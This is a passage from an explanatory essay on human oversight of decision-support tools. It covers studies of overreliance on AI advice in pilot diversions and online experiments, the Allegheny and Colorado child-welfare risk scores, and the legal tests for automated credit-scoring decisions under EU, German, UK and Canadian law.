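Pilots with recommendations didn't decide faster than pilots with hints either. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, pilots with hints 99 seconds sooner, and pilots with both 119 seconds sooner. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. The 85-second and 82-second differences both fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Many of the pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca for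 any urgent case while watching the hints, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without hints had to check it first. In the Hamburg scenario, which wasn't urgent, decision times barely differed.

I would be cautious about carrying these results into a real cockpit, which has two pilots who are trained to challenge each other.

The scenarios also began only a couple of minutes before each emergency, so the experiment can't show whether pilots would still look at the hints after hundreds of uneventful flights. Of the 32 pilots, 30 said the tool's greatest value was its quick overview of information. Even the plain table provided that overview, and its users fell into the Hanover trap least often.

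### Why explanations often fail

An explanation of how a tool weighed its data can't reveal a problem that isn't in the data, so explaining recommendations, the usual remedy for overreliance, won't always help people spot a bad one. The pilots with recommendations had an explanation of sorts, because yellow and red highlights marked every criterion that an airport barely met or failed, but six of the eight still missed the traffic. The pilots' questions were mostly about what the numbers covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach.

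Explanations can also fail when all the relevant facts are available. In an experiment in Zhang's thesis, 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with an AI's help. Some participants also saw how parts of the text had contributed to the AI's answer. These explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy, but the benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and with the hardest ones the explanations tended to increase overreliance. To check an explanation, people need some idea of the right answer, which they lack in hard cases. In a smaller experiment, which used brain-wave recordings to measure the mental workload of 34 people, participants also relied on the AI less appropriately when decisions were difficult, and explanations had no significant effect.

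According to another experiment that Zhang cites, explanations do help when they make the answer easier to check. A pilot can verify a claim in seconds if the tool points to the line in a weather report where the wind limit appears, but a chart of how strongly wind influenced the score doesn't help the pilot check it.

Practice doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave 47 people 50 biographies, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Overreliance grew over time in both groups, so tiredness from a long session probably wasn't the only cause.

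### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing aims to reduce overreliance by interrupting people's habit of quickly accepting whatever is on the screen. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. The first asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so they could compare the two. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, in the hope that they would form a view in the meantime. The third showed the advice only if they clicked a button, much as Tutor CoPilot does, on the theory that people pay more attention to advice they have asked for.

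The 199 participants in the analysis looked at photographs of meals. They had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

| Share who found the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
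| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference, so people must have lost nearly as much by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice. Neither group came close to the AI's own 75%, so this was far from complementarity.

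Asking people first is meant to prevent anchoring, a problem pilots already know from working with each other. One participant in the simulator study said that if a captain starts by naming a favourite airport, the first officer will probably just agree, so a good captain lets the other pilot speak first. A failsafe that waits for a radiologist's verdict on a mammogram works the same way.

Answering first has drawbacks beyond the risk that people stick to their first judgement. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that someone who answers first still has to make sense of a finished recommendation afterwards. The person also gets no help during the hardest part of the work. Zhang and Reicherts suggest giving support when the person has a rough plan but hasn't settled on it. Their suggestion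 is plausible, but they base it mainly on their own small studies.

More recent work suggests that the content of the interruption matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before reviewing the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants found it more helpful, however, to be asked what would happen if a key step changed. Combining the two sets of questions seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have done harm.

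A company that chose between these designs by asking its users would therefore have picked the wrong one. Adding more interruptions doesn't always help, though. Chappidi and colleagues cite work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and they mention alert fatigue among doctors as a risk.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. In this approach, called evaluative AI, the person suggests possible answers and the model supplies evidence for and against each. A pilot might ask about Hanover and Berlin and learn that Hanover has a dry runway and good ground connections, while Berlin is closer. The model doesn't favor either airport, so the pilot has no recommendation to accept.

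Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on the "weight of evidence", a standard measure of how far a fact should shift belief in a hypothesis. For a fact e and a hypothesis h, it is

weight = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

The weight is positive if the fact is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose an irregular border appears on 60% of melanomas and 15% of harmless moles. The ratio is 4, so the weight is positive and an irregular border counts in favour of melanoma. A fact that is equally common in both has a weight of zero and does not help the doctor distinguish them. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that presents this kind of evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses.

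Le and colleagues found in experiments that people made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with recommendations and relied on the AI less, although underreliance rose slightly. Holmberg and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the model still produces the evidence by itself. A person weighing a list of pros and cons may never notice what is missing from it, and this list would also have omitted the traffic at Hanover.

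An experiment at the University of Lübeck had the opposite result. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues (2025) asked 99 people to judge whether social media posts contained misinformation. Each person judged five posts with each of two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One chatbot began with a verdict, such as that the post probably contained misinformation. The other began by saying only that there were many opinions about the post and offering to help. People judged 82% of posts correctly with the verdict and 76% without it. They also sent slightly fewer messages when given a verdict (1.14 per post against 1.29), and their trust in the two chatbots didn't differ significantly.

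This is a warning that more engagement doesn't guarantee better answers, but it isn't a fair test of Miller's proposal. Some participants sent no messages. The recommending chatbot still gave them a verdict, but the other gave them no help. The paper also doesn't report whether any of the verdicts were wrong. If they were all right, thinking for themselves could only make people's answers worse, and the experiment couldn't detect overreliance.

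### The same contrast with a language model

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) moved the comparison from aviation to investing. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage a portfolio of funds for a cautious 40-year-old. Each participant used two assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, participants wrote a plan and their reasons for it, and the assistant added comments on risks and gaps to their text.

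People took about 17 minutes with ExtendAI and 9 with RecommendAI, and nearly all the extra time went into writing the plan. The quality of the portfolios differed only slightly, with ExtendAI users spreading their money over more countries and RecommendAI users balancing it better across industries. Because there were so few participants, the researchers reported only averages and percentages and didn't test for significance.

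Participants' feelings about their decisions differed more between the two assistants. With RecommendAI, 86% felt confident in their choices before seeing the results, but only 43% were satisfied afterwards. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. RecommendAI also gave more people new insights (67% against 52%), which makes sense, because comments on a person's own plan rarely lead to a completely different plan. Participants split evenly on which assistant they preferred.

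As in the pilot studies, people who had worked out a plan could use the AI's comments to improve it. But pilots with a sick passenger can't spend eight extra minutes writing, as investors can. The hints avoided this delay in the simulator because pilots did the thinking before the emergency.

### When engagement is worth the cost

Designs that make people think harder help when the advice is wrong and hurt when it is right. Let q be the share of wrong recommendations, G the gain in accuracy on those cases, and L the loss on the others. Extra engagement then improves overall accuracy when

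q × G > (1 − q) × L.

In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, so G was 19 percentage points. The overall averages imply that L, the loss in accuracy when the AI was right, was roughly 5 points. The gain and the loss balance when the AI's error rate, q, is 5/(5 + 19), or about 21%. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above that point, so forcing made little difference overall. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, with the same G and L, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points.

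However, some mistakes do more damage than others. If accepting a bad recommendation does ten times as much damage as rejecting a good one, the balance point falls from 21% to under 3%. These figures come from one online experiment about food. G and L would surely differ in other settings, but a designer could measure both in a trial.

So recommendations should be preferred when the model is more accurate than the person, has the relevant facts, and handles many similar cases in which a single error does little harm. Miller accepts that they may be the best choice for decisions at scale, and Holmberg and colleagues accept high automation where stakes are low or time is critical. Engagement should be preferred when the person knows things the model doesn't and a bad recommendation could be disastrous. Engagement also has benefits that the formula leaves out, since people who stop making decisions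 may lose the skill. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists this loss of professional skill among current worries about language models.

Diversions mostly call for engagement. They are also rare. The pilots in the simulator study had made a median of 1.5 in their careers, so they would have almost no chance to learn from experience when a tool's recommendations are wrong. As a compromise, several of them suggested that the tool show its recommendation only after the pilot has chosen an airport. Combined with hints during normal flight, this would let pilots prepare early and still get a second opinion. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested that design. In the closest version they did test, the recommendation appeared as soon as the pilot reported the emergency, and three of the eight pilots still chose Hanover.

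## Risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the child-protection hotline took more than 10,000 calls in 2016 about neglect and other concerns short of legally defined abuse, the Associated Press (2017) reported. When someone such as a teacher or relative calls, a call screener writes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. Failing to investigate may leave a child in danger, but an investigation can itself be intrusive and traumatic.

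State law requires staff to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse, as the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) explains in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). They can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, which make up about four in five referrals. Since August 2016, a risk score from a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has supported these decisions.

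### How the score works

The model draws on a county data warehouse. In 2017 the warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). The records cover child welfare, mental health and addiction services, jail, juvenile justice, public benefits and the largest school districts. Screeners could already search much of this data, but one referral can involve hundreds of data items on several adults and children. The model turns those items into a single number from 1 to 20.

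*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the tool, which ran until late 2018. The tool combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Staff saw only the highest score any child received on either model. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

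The score appeared on a picture of a thermometer, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). Scores up to 9 counted as low risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 or more as high. If any child's foster-care score reached 18, the screen instead showed a "mandatory screen-in" message, which made investigation the default. The supervisor could override that default, but had to document the reasons for review.

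The second version dropped data on public benefits and added birth records. It was also the first to use the current allegation, though only as a broad category such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict".

It isn't entirely clear whether screeners judge the case before they see the score. Cheng and colleagues write that screeners made a recommendation and then ran the tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that screeners used the score to make the recommendation. The two papers come from largely the same team and describe the same office. In either case, the supervisor, who makes the final decision, receives the allegation, the recommendation and the score together, and so has little protection against anchoring.

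### Eighteen months of faulty scores

For roughly the first year and a half, a software fault made some scores wrong. Certain database queries returned zero when they shouldn't have, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. The fault made it possible to check whether staff followed bad scores, which researchers could not ethically have introduced on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and analysed 11,802 referrals.

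The tool changed which referrals staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of discretionary referrals both before and after its introduction, but among referrals whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, though. They investigated 66% of all referrals that carried the flag, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations of referrals that should have scored higher led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% for the rest, so the extra attention seems to have been justified.

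They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones, so an inflated score can lead to a needless investigation.

The simplest explanation for the corrections is that staff could still open the original records, which clearly showed the missing history. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. That question has become more pressing, because four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed had never done the job without the score.

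### What screeners know that the model doesn't

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing the nine screeners and four supervisors. They saw staff override the tool because of private information, meaning information that the person has and the model lacks. Staff in the glitch study overrode it for a different reason.

In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of the father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative staying with the family, about whom the model had no data. Staff also recognised what they called retaliation reports, in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each report can raise the score, even if the child is safe.

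A better database would have prevented the errors of 2016 and 2017, but staff would still need to make overrides like these. A county database won't list a visiting uncle before someone calls about him, and an angry ex-husband's motives may only become clear on the phone.

To use private information well, however, a screener has to know what the score already includes. A screener who sees a score of 17 and then worries about the mother's criminal record may be counting that record twice. Most of the staff knew very little about what went into the score. Their training had covered how to run the tool, and the county withheld details of the model so that they couldn't manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

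Because of the secrecy, staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, and sometimes ran it with and without a family member to see how much that person affected the score. One screener asked the interviewer which data the model used. These methods often gave staff a decent sense of how the scores behaved, but the scores still regularly surprised them.

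On their visits, the researchers saw how overrides happen, but they couldn't tell how often overrides are right. Only seven of the 32 calls they observed led to a recommendation made with the tool, and the researchers didn't track what happened to the children afterwards. To find out whether a score helps, researchers need to compare what happens to children with and without it.

### Fewer injuries in Colorado

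Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool by the same developers in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to have a score available or not. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new referrals. Someone read out the whole allegation, then someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score, and the team discussed the case until everyone agreed. Staff didn't have to use the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

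The researchers linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Children whose households had a score available had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect. This average difference is small because most children in the trial came to no measurable harm, and the gains were concentrated among the few who suffered most. About 0.6% of children with a score available were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with 1.5% of those without one.

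The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The result for injuries narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the result for the index narrowly met it (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the index's six components in advance, but not the index itself. A temporary fault hid the score from the team for about a tenth of the children who should have had one. These children did no better than those in the control group, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the results.

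The teams achieved this without following the score. They still investigated about 30% of referrals and were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. But they made better choices among children with similar scores. When the team had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it didn't, and the children the team decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards.

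The meeting notes suggest how this happened. With a score available, teams wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those with notes containing question marks or words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together the family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. If so, the tool was officially decision support, but much of its benefit came from doing preparatory work for the teams. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding people to think about the past.

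State law ruled out testing whether the model would have done better alone, so the researchers estimated it. They compared the teams that had the score with a hypothetical rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where they had no data, they made assumptions that favored the model. The teams still did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Grimon and Mills call this complementarity, which seems likely but isn't proven.

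Transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, show a similar pattern. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones, but rarely changed a decision to match. The caseworkers did not object to algorithms in principle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on history and lacked context.

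### A prediction about the future, a decision about today

The caseworkers had a point. The score predicts a later event in the county's records, while the worker has to judge whether the current allegation calls for an investigation. An accurate score can therefore be high when the allegation doesn't call for one, or low when it does.

In an invented referral, a school secretary reports that seven-year-old Leo came to school without a coat three times in January. The records show nine earlier referrals, an older brother who spent a year in foster care, and a father who has been to jail. The tool gives Leo a score of 20. In the Colorado tool, that score meant a 48% chance that the child would go into foster care within two years.

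The screener rings the school and learns that Leo's mother has now brought him a coat. An investigator also visited the family three weeks ago about something else and found the children safe. The screener recommends leaving the family alone, and the supervisor agrees and writes down why. Sixteen months later Leo's mother starts drinking again, and he goes into foster care.

The tool's prediction was reasonable because families with Leo's history face a high risk, and it would have been just as reasonable if he had stayed at home. The screener was also right, because a missing coat that has since turned up is no reason to investigate. But the screener's decision would count as wrong if it were graded against the tool's target. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compare this to judging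 players by their performance in a game they are "not actually playing".

Even if reducing long-term harm were the only goal, the riskiest child wouldn't always be the best one to visit. What matters is how much the visit changes:

benefit of a visit = risk without the visit − risk with it.

Suppose Leo's risk of serious harm is 48%, and a second visit within a month would reduce it to 47%. Another child's risk is 14%, but nobody has visited the family, and a visit would reduce it to 6%. Visiting the second child reduces risk by eight times as much. Grimon and Mills suspect that the Colorado teams reasoned this way, since many of the highest-scoring children already had an open case or a recent investigation.

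Foster care is also an imperfect measure of harm because the authorities decide who is placed in it. A model trained on past placements therefore learns partly how they have treated families. The developers chose it because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's data. On its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county now says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An older version of the page described the score as predicting future involvement in child welfare, which was less alarming and, for the versions of the tool described here, more accurate. A supervisor who reads a score of 20 as a forecast of harm will find it much harder to overrule.

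### Does the score make decisions less fair?

Black families in the United States face more investigations than white families. Critics of tools like Allegheny's argue that models trained on records of these investigations will reproduce the bias. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing what staff decided with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every referral that scored 15 or more. They later redid the analysis because the county told them the data contained errors. These are the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues for discretionary referrals between 2015 and 2018.

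| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The score alone would have more than doubled the gap, and staff prevented this by disagreeing with it. However, the correction also weakened the comparison. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered. In the corrected data, it would have led to investigations for 58% of children, against about 47% under staff decisions, and this difference may explain some of the extra gap. In the original data, the score alone produced a larger gap than staff decisions at every cut-off they tried from 10 upwards, so the direction of the result is probably right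 even if 17.9 points is too high.

The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. At first, the score alone seemed to predict later placements and reports better than staff decisions did, by 4.5 points. With the corrected data, staff decisions did better by 2 points. The researchers now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate, a sensible position given the reversal.

Unequal rates of investigation can be fair if some groups of children need more help. Critics object to the choice of data and doubt that the records can show this need reliably, partly because poverty can look like neglect. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI failures, summarises an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. Some critics reject the whole debate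 about accuracy and fairness, because taking part means accepting a system that they think treats Black families unjustly.

Defenders reply that the tool should be compared with the same staff working without a score. On that comparison it looks much better. A study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which a journal accepted in May 2026, found that the Allegheny tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home. According to the county's summary of an earlier version of the study, the gap in investigations shrank by 46% and the gap in removals by 73%. The summary also reports an evaluation that the county commissioned from researchers at Stanford University, who estimated that the gap in investigations fell by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared. Neither result was statistically significant, and the comparison also spans the start of the pandemic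 and several other policy changes.

The county's third piece of evidence is the Colorado trial, which it says significantly reduced racial and other gaps in hospital visits. That claim is out of date, because Grimon and Mills have since found that a software command had overstated the significance. They report in their current paper that the reductions can't be distinguished from zero. The trial included only about 170 Black children, too few to determine whether the racial gap narrowed.

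Both sides can be right about what they measured. Decisions based on the score alone would be more unequal than the staff's, but staff who see the score may treat families more equally than staff who don't, for example because a low score makes them reconsider a hasty suspicion. The corrected table shows only a slight improvement, while Rittenhouse and colleagues, using a different method, found a large one. None of this evidence supports letting the score decide alone.

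### The pressure to go along

Critics also worry that staff are less free to disagree than the county suggests. According to the corrected data, 26% of children in discretionary referrals had scores that triggered the mandatory flag. The share was 33% for Black children and 21% for white children. Supervisors need no special justification to investigate these families, but if they decide not to, they must leave a written explanation, which someone may reread if the child later comes to harm. Kawakami and colleagues found that such organisational pressures affected how much staff relied on the score, separately from how much they trusted it.

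Staff often override the flag, as the county can point out. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff declined to investigate about a third of flagged referrals, and Cheng and colleagues, who counted children over a longer period, put the figure at 21%. Both rates are high for a flag that is called mandatory, but they don't measure how many other families supervisors would have chosen not to investigate if overriding the flag had required no paperwork.

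The Colorado trial helps show whether the flag is worth having, because teams there saw the score without any default. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams didn't investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden, but only 0.1 above when teams could see it. Forcing teams to investigate these children would therefore have prevented little further harm. The estimate is based on few children in one county (p = 0.07), but it suggests that Allegheny could get most of the benefit by showing the score and dropping the flag. Allegheny could test this by removing the flag for a random half of referrals.

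Some critics fear that the county will automate the decision to save money. Its leaders say they never use the tool that way. Credit scoring raises the related questions of when a score is legally a decision and whether human oversight can make such systems safe, which the scholar Ben Green doubts.

### Who still uses these tools

Allegheny County was still using its tool in autumn 2026 and has advised other places on building their own. Versions by the same developers have run in Colorado and California, and Grimon and Mills report that more agencies have adopted the Colorado tool since the trial. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over its first two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills compare this with a public saving of about $1.25 million, which assumes that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment and that maltreatment costs the public at least $62,500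 per child.

Elsewhere the record is mixed. A 2021 ACLU survey, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare. Illinois and Los Angeles County each dropped a private company's product after a short trial because it made too many errors and nobody outside the company could inspect it. Los Angeles later turned to the team behind the Allegheny tool. Oregon dropped its own tool in 2022, and Grimon and Mills cite this decision as an example of concern about bias holding back adoption.

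## Credit scores and the legal test for an automated decision

Allegheny County can say that a supervisor makes the final decision on every referral. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders and other companies. It similarly argued that these companies made the actual decisions. A lender could blame the score for a refusal, but usually couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA kept the details secret.

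European data-protection law has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone, so it matters whether the lender or the credit agency SCHUFA made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that SCHUFA's credit score can itself be such a decision, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

### A refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In 2018 she complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how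 to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The court treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Another article entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

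The judges considered each condition in turn. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and they read the word broadly enough to include a calculated score. A computer had plainly produced the score by itself. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

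The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to give OQ the information she wanted, even though it held that information, and the bank might have to provide it without having it.

Under this reasoning, the decision happens before any bank employee is involved. An employee who later reads the file doesn't make the score any less automated, and helps the bureau's case only by giving enough weight to factors other than the score. Oddly, whether the same calculation counts as a decision can depend on which lender receives it, and SCHUFA can't tell from its own data.

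Credit scoring could continue after the ruling because the exceptions still apply. The Court of Justice left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because the German provision covered the use of scores but not their calculation.

### Three lenders

Suppose three lenders each receive 1,000 applications, and 100 of the applicants have a low score.

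The first lender always follows the score. Its software refuses all 100, and nobody looks at the files. The score clearly determines the result, so calculating it is an automated decision. The lender's own refusal is also an automated decision.

The second lender has an employee read every application, and the employee follows the score in 95% of cases. That sounds close to "almost all cases", but very different practices can produce the same figure. If the employee's 50 departures from the score are all loans to people with low scores, half of the low scorers get their money, and a low score is far from decisive. If they are all refusals of people with good scores, every low scorer is refused. It is therefore more useful to measure the share of low scorers whom the lender refuses. If that share is also 95%, the score probably counts as a decision.

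A 95% refusal rate for low scorers doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because the employee might have refused most of the same people for their low income. The lender could test this by hiding the score in a random sample of applications. If refusals of low scorers fell to 60% in that sample, the score would be making a large difference, but if they fell only to 93%, it would be making very little. The Court of Justice didn't ask for such a test or set a percentage. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, as an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out.

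The third lender weighs the score with many other factors, including income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan. It refuses 40 of the 100 low scorers and 135 of the other 900. The score affects the outcome but doesn't determine it, so the score probably isn't itself an automated decision. German judges have taken this view where the lender keeps real discretion. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), from a Bavarian appeal court, likewise rules out an injunction against scoring unless the claimant shows a decision that rested decisively on the score.

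However, a lender can list ten factors and still give one of them nearly all the weight. And if the third lender's software combines the factors and rejects applicants without an employee's involvement, the lender is itself making automated decisions, whether or not SCHUFA's score counts as one.

### What an applicant can find out

In February 2025, the Court of Justice returned to the question of what explanation people are owed, in a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check suggested that she couldn't pay. The judges held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the bureau had used and how, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, for example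 that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

German courts still disagreed about whether credit bureaus must explain their scores. In April 2025 the regional court LG München II (2025) held that a bureau owes no such explanation without an Article 22 decision and can rely on trade secrecy. Later that month another regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), rejected the trade-secrecy defence and required an explanation of which data affected the score and how much weight each had. In November the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA had to explain a score of 85.96% to a consumer who had failed to get a loan, as PPC Land reported in *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

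On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice partly overturned four appeal rulings against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for another hearing. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, SCHUFA had already given the claimants their scores, their estimated probabilities of paying and the types of data used, but the claimants wanted to see the method behind the scores.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that people can demand this deeper explanation only if the score has had a noticeable effect on a contract. But the judges made that effect easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a score and the company refuses the contract shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason, so applicants no longer need the bank's internal memos. For the second lender, this presumption may matter more than any percentage, because the lender or the bureau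 now has to show that something else led to the refusal.

Hubrig makes the fair objection that people get the full explanation only after the harm is done. Someone who could have corrected a wrong entry before applying for a mortgage may find it only after losing the house. A simpler score would reduce the problem. SCHUFA's older scores for six industries used more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek (2025), and in spring 2026 the company began switching to a new score with twelve. A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. Applicants still can't learn from either change how much weight a particular bank gives to the score.

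### Britain, Brussels and Canada

In February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with more permissive rules. Companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The British test depends mainly on what the lender's staff do, because a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

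The EU and British tests could give different results for the second lender. Suppose its employee reads every file carefully and still refuses nearly all low scorers. Under the EU test, the score probably counts as an automated decision because of its role in the refusals. In Britain, the lender's refusal probably wouldn't count as one, because the employee read the file carefully. If the employee just clicks "confirm", the refusal is likely to be an automated decision under both tests.

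The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It is now unclear whether an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract when an employee could have made it instead. Under the proposal, it can. The first lender could then keep its automatic refusals as long as it offered the safeguards. It would still matter whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The existing text applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

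Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to decision support as well. The Act classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The original date applies unless the delay became law before then.

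Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has covered federal government systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so its coverage does not depend on whether a system advises or decides. Before using such a system, a department must complete an impact assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. At the two lower levels the system can decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision.

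The directive would cover all three lending systems if Canadian departments ran them, but it doesn't bind private banks. A department can't avoid it by adding an official who simply approves the system's output. Such broad coverage means paperwork for some fairly harmless tools, though the heavier duties apply only at the higher levels, to systems that could do more damage.

### What makes a review meaningful

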